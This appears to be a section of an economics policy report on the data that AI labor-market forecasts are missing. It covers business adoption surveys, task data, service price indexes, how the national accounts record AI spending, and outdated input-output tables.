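Most modelers start from exposure scores because they cover every occupation. But these scores estimate what AI could do, while a forecast needs the share of each industry's work that people actually do with AI and the hours this saves. Economists disagree even about how many businesses use AI. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a paper for the think tank Economic Innovation Group, Goldschlag (2026) found estimates for 2025 ranging from 9 to 78 percent. Much of the spread comes from differences in what each source counts as use.

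| Source | What counts as use | US businesses using AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, September 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | about 10 |
| Census Bureau, November 2025 | AI in any business function | about 17 |
| Ramp, an expense-management company, February 2026 | A paid subscription to an AI product | 48 |
| Survey of executives, run with central banks | Text generation with a language model | 54 |
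| Same survey of executives | Any AI-related technology, including robots and autonomous vehicles | 78 |

The Census figure rose by 70 percent because the Bureau reworded its question. Errors of that kind directly affect forecasts. In the formula by Filippucci and colleagues, adoption of 9 percent raises productivity in finance by 1.3 percent, and adoption of 78 percent raises it by 11 percent. The formula's input is the share of firms that use AI intensively, and Carollo and colleagues conclude that most firms use it lightly or not at all. The right adoption rate is therefore probably near the bottom of the range, but no survey reports it by industry.

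The Census Bureau has two main surveys that ask firms about AI. Its Annual Business Survey covers at least 300,000 firms and has room for detailed questions. But Census doesn't ask about AI every year, and it didn't release the answers about 2020–22 until the fall of 2024. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey comes out every two weeks, but only 10 to 15 percent of firms respond. Census also withholds about 28 percent of the state-level figures to protect confidentiality. Goldschlag recommends putting AI questions in the annual survey every year.

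Firms' expectations may help forecast AI use over the next few months. TechInformed, citing a BEA working paper, reports that in late 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew 14 percent. Their expectations were more accurate by the end of 2025, when over 20 percent expected to be using AI six months later and just over 21 percent were. The reasons early adopters gave for using AI were less helpful, since they didn't consistently match what later happened in their industries.

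AI companies have better data than any survey on what people do with their products. In Anthropic's first index of Claude conversations, software development and writing made up about half of all use, and 36 percent of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. But one company's data cover only its own users, and the company usually can't tell which industry a customer belongs to. The official classification assigns an industry to each establishment, meaning a single workplace, while an AI company may know only which firm pays the bill.

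Goldschlag proposes that AI companies share lists of their business customers with the statistical agencies. The agencies could then match the lists to confidential employment records, as Census already does with patent holders. In Brookings' *Counting AI*, Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson propose an index that would combine surveys with AI companies' usage data to track adoption by sector and region. Of the proposed remedies, these two would come closest to providing the number that the models need.

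Until the missing data exist, economists who study past effects will keep sorting jobs by their exposure to AI, but exposed jobs also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. Two studies that Goldschlag cites found that exposed jobs had begun to decline before ChatGPT's release. A third found that work-from-home policies predicted the fall in early-career hiring better than AI adoption did. A modeler who uses the decline in exposed jobs to set the size of the AI shock might therefore be measuring the effect of remote work as well. The choice of dates also matters, as Highfill and Samuels's results were less robust when they changed their assumption about when AI became widespread.

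Under a bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, big companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off because of AI, according to *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), from Senator Mark Warner's office. The reports would also cover new hires, according to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025). *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, counts the act among six bills on AI and the labor market that members introduced in the year to March 2026.

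GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Goldschlag expects this to get harder as firms combine AI with other investments, though he thinks self-reports could be useful in the short run. Even accurate reports would help only indirectly with second-order effects. An accounting firm could report the bookkeepers it dismissed because of AI, but it wouldn't know that its landlord had dismissed a cleaner after the firm gave up a floor of offices.

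### Tasks, occupations and industries

The scores are based on lists of tasks, mostly from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. O*NET gives each occupation one profile, so a bookkeeper at a builder and a bookkeeper at an accounting firm get the same score even if they do quite different work. Workers and experts rate tasks from a list, which according to Gallup is slow to include new tasks. O*NET also has no clear production schedule, which makes it a poor record of how an occupation changes.

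BLS already collects some of the missing data. Employers describe the tasks of their jobs in its Occupational Requirements Survey, but at the time of Gallup's report BLS published the physical requirements and left the task descriptions uncoded. Gallup suggested coding them and also recording how many hours people spend on each task at work, much as BLS's time-use survey does for the whole day. If administrative assistants spent fewer hours arranging meetings after their employers bought scheduling software, the data would show the drop and what they did instead. Knowing what they did instead would help most, because it would distinguish a task that AI took over from a job that disappeared.

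Business surveys also rarely establish which tasks the technology does. The European Union's survey of firms includes a question on whether robots clean, move goods in warehouses or patrol buildings, while Gallup found that US surveys covered only robot use in general. Census has since collected more detail. According to Goldschlag, 44 percent of the firms that use AI say it helps workers with their tasks, 10 percent that it replaces tasks, and 11 percent that it has created new ones. Of the firms that report replacement, 71 percent say it affects a small number of tasks. This is evidence that augmentation is more common than replacement, but it counts firms, not hours of work. A modeler therefore can't use it to set the parameter that determines how much of the work AI automates in Lennox and Dixon's simulations.

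The best way to fill the data gap for the job-search channel is to add workers' occupations to existing records. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which Census builds from employers' reports to state unemployment insurance systems, cover millions of workers but don't include their occupations. Washington state already requires employers to report occupation codes, and for workers in other states Goldschlag suggests taking occupations from income tax returns. Economists could then follow accountants who leave accounting firms and see who hires them, which an input-output table cannot show. Coordinating the states would be difficult, and Census would need permission to use the tax data.

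### Prices, and how buyers respond to them

Modelers such as Carpena and Galle rely on older shocks for the elasticities because AI has not yet produced enough price changes to study. Estimating the response to AI requires data on prices that fell because of AI and on the quantities customers bought before and after the drop. Official price indexes for services are a weak source for those prices.

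Suppose law firms' revenue rises 3 percent in a year, with no change in staff. If the official price index rose 5 percent, clients must have bought about 2 percent less, which suggests an elasticity of 0.4 and an increase in labor per unit of output. But suppose AI also made the advice faster and more thorough, so that the price of a given quality of advice fell 5 percent. Then clients bought 8 percent more, the elasticity is 1.7, and labor per unit of output fell 8 percent. The same revenue leads to opposite forecasts for legal jobs, depending on the price index.

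Since 2023, BLS has mostly not published its consumer price index for legal services, according to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026). BEA kept using the unpublished values, which moved erratically, and planned to replace them from 2024 onward with an index built from producer prices. The new index should be steadier, but it won't necessarily capture changes in quality. For consumer software, where record price increases may partly reflect added AI features, BEA planned to combine the consumer price index with producer prices for games and hosting.

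BEA's new method for portfolio management could hide AI's effects altogether. BEA planned to use BLS's survey of employment in the industry to estimate how much of the service households buy, instead of dividing their spending by a price index. If advisers used AI to serve a fifth more clients with the same staff, the estimate wouldn't rise unless BEA also adjusted it for productivity. Without that adjustment, economists using those figures would find no fall in labor per unit of output.

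The price of AI depends on what counts as a unit. In *Measuring the AI economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that the AI industry's quality-adjusted output grew more than 2,500 percent, or at least 26-fold, in each of 2024 and 2025. If spending had tripled in one of those years, the price of a constant-quality unit would have dropped by nearly 90 percent, even if the price of a typical subscription had stayed the same. Modelers forecasting how fast firms will replace staff as AI gets cheaper have to choose between such measures. To estimate the cost of memory chips, Federal Reserve (2026) economists use Korean export prices, because two Korean companies supply roughly 70 percent of one of the main types.

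Better price data would narrow the range of estimated elasticities, but only after some years. Estimating an elasticity also requires firms or regions where prices fell for reasons unrelated to demand, and a price index alone doesn't provide those.

### Where the national accounts put AI

An input-output model tracks purchases that firms use up in production, and much of what firms spend on AI falls outside that category. In the BEA working paper *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) use three simplified transactions to show how the national accounts treat this spending.

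| Transaction | How BEA records it | Effect on the buyer's purchases from other industries |
|---|---|---|
| A telephone company pays a software firm $100 for an AI customer service program | Investment in software | None |
| The telephone company develops the same kind of program itself, at a value of $100 | $50 of investment in research and $50 in software, with $100 added to the company's operating surplus | None |
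| A software firm pays $25 for a three-month license to an AI coding tool | Purchase of an input | Up by $25 |

In all three cases a company pays for AI that might replace some of its staff, but only the license appears in the buyer's column of the table. Building a program in-house even makes the company look more profitable that year. Counting a program that lasts for years as an asset, like a machine, makes sense for measuring GDP, but a modeler who reads the cost of AI from the table of purchases will underestimate it.

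In the two-industry economy, the price of services fell 4.7 percent when AI saved a tenth of the labor in services and cost 0.02 units of AI services per unit of output. If service firms instead bought custom programs for the same yearly cost, the table would show lower wages but no new purchase, and a modeler who left profit per unit unchanged would forecast a fall of 6.9 percent. If the true cost were 0.04, the price would fall only 2.4 percent, and the forecast saving for clients would be almost three times the actual saving. The modeler would also miss the software firm's new orders unless the forecast raised investment demand to include them.

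AI purchases that are recorded in the input-output table are hard to identify. BEA's accounts are detailed enough to distinguish three types of powered saw blade for woodworking, but Highfill and colleagues note that they have no product category for AI alone. Adding an AI industry to the table therefore requires a column for what AI companies buy, which Lennox and Dixon had to assume, and a row for which industries buy from them.

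Data on AI spending by industry may be the first of the missing data to arrive. The Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey for 2025 was due to include a question on what firms in many sectors spend on AI. In mid-2026 the latest available results were for 2023, so the answers may not arrive until 2028. They will also miss AI built into other software when the buyer doesn't know it is there.

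Arora (2026), BEA's director, promised experimental statistics within the year on the size of the American AI economy, covering activities such as building data centers, developing algorithms and using energy. Official accounts of this kind usually take years because BEA has to agree on a definition, find data and secure money for staff. Highfill and colleagues warn that most candidate sources mix AI with other products. The statistics should still be a better basis for the column than a modeler's guess, but a figure for the industry's total size won't show who its customers are.

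Data on equipment purchases are also limited. According to *Network structure of inter-industry flows* (2012), most input-output tables record which industry sells a capital good but not which one buys it. BEA has published tables of these purchases by buyer and seller for only a handful of years. Vom Lehn and Winberry (2019) add that those tables leave out most intellectual property, such as software, and that BEA's classification changed between tables. For *The Investment Network, Sectoral Comovement, and the Changing U.S. Business Cycle*, they built their own series of investment flows between 35 sectors from 1947 to 2017. A few industries make most investment goods, and in their model, shocks to those industries and their main suppliers have large effects on total employment.

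The gap is smaller for AI in one respect. A few cloud companies buy much of the computing equipment and rent it to AI developers, so the first buyer is usually known. But an accounting firm's AI program runs on machines owned by a company two or three transactions away, and a modeler estimating how many chips it will take to automate accounting has to guess at each step. Robots and other machines that firms install themselves will widen the gap as they spread.

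### Old tables and unseen customers

BEA publishes its input-output accounts at three levels of detail, with 21, 71 and 405 industries (Molnár and Csala, 2022, *Topology-dependence of propagation mechanisms in the production network*). The less detailed tables come out every year, but the 71-industry table combines accounting with engineering, advertising, management consulting and scientific research in one row. AI may affect these industries in very different ways.

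The detailed input-output table appears about every five years. The latest describes 2017, and BEA (2023) scheduled it for release in September 2023. The 2026 update was annual, so it included no new detailed table. With the same six-year lag, the table for 2022 would appear around 2028, but it would cover only the first month after ChatGPT's release. The first detailed table from the generative AI period would describe 2027 and appear around 2033. Commercial models have the same delay. IMPLAN's *2017 BEA Benchmark I-O Tables Incorporated* explains that the company's widely used regional model uses each detailed table as its base for the following five years.

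Using an old input-output table probably does only modest harm to a forecast. Pichler and colleagues forecast the fall in British output in 2020 to within a percentage point, using a table for 2014. Kehoe and colleagues tested trade forecasts and got almost the same correlations when they left out the links between industries. Both results concern output or exports, so an old table could do more harm to a forecast of jobs at suppliers. It will do most harm in industries whose mix of inputs is changing fastest, such as computing and electricity. Old tables also limit what economists can learn from computerization, because industry definitions changed between the detailed tables up to 2002, and BEA advises against treating them as a series.

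Even a current input-output table gives only an average for each industry, and AI use is concentrated among large and young firms. If large accounting firms cut their fees, only their own clients gain. To trace that effect, a modeler would need to know which firms buy from which, and US companies generally don't have to disclose this. *Reconstructing firm-level input-output networks from partial information* (2023) notes that US companies don't separate their sales to other firms from their sales to final buyers, so economists have to estimate the network from partial data.

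Payment records can fill some of this gap. Goldschlag cites a study of Ramp's customers, which found that businesses that had relied on online freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr spent less there as they spent more on AI. An exposure score for those businesses' own staff would not capture this second-order effect, in which a supplier loses orders because its customer adopts AI. But Ramp's customers are a selected group, and Goldschlag warns that a private company can stop producing such data whenever doing so is no longer profitable.

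### Work that no past data describe

Surveys, linked records and better price indexes could in time supply most of the numbers in the ranking table, at least for AI as firms use it now. They can't supply data on the inputs and customers of products that nobody sells yet. Among firms that use AI, 11 percent report new tasks, which is a first sign of new work, but the figure doesn't show how many people do these tasks, what they are paid, or whether AI will soon do the tasks too.

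The earliest evidence will probably come from new firms, which introduce a disproportionate share of new products. Goldschlag recommends expanding a method that uses language-processing software to identify AI businesses from their applications for employer tax numbers. Firms file these applications before they hire anyone, so the counts could give up to two years' notice of where new employers will appear. The counts would help a forecaster decide which industries to watch, but they would not show how large any of those industries will grow.

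Data from the first years of adoption may also mislead forecasters about whether AI raises or lowers the need for labor. An analysis of Census surveys of manufacturers, which Goldschlag summarizes, found that AI lowered labor productivity at first and that growth came later. An economist who estimated labor coefficients during the early decline would project that AI creates work in the adopting industry. More data from the same years would make that estimate more precise but would not account for the later growth.

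The elasticity estimates have a similar limit. They come from price changes of a few percent, and nobody has observed the market for audits or legal advice after prices fell by 80 percent. Clients might buy many times as much, or no more than they do now. Until prices fall that far in some service, a forecast has to give results for both cases.
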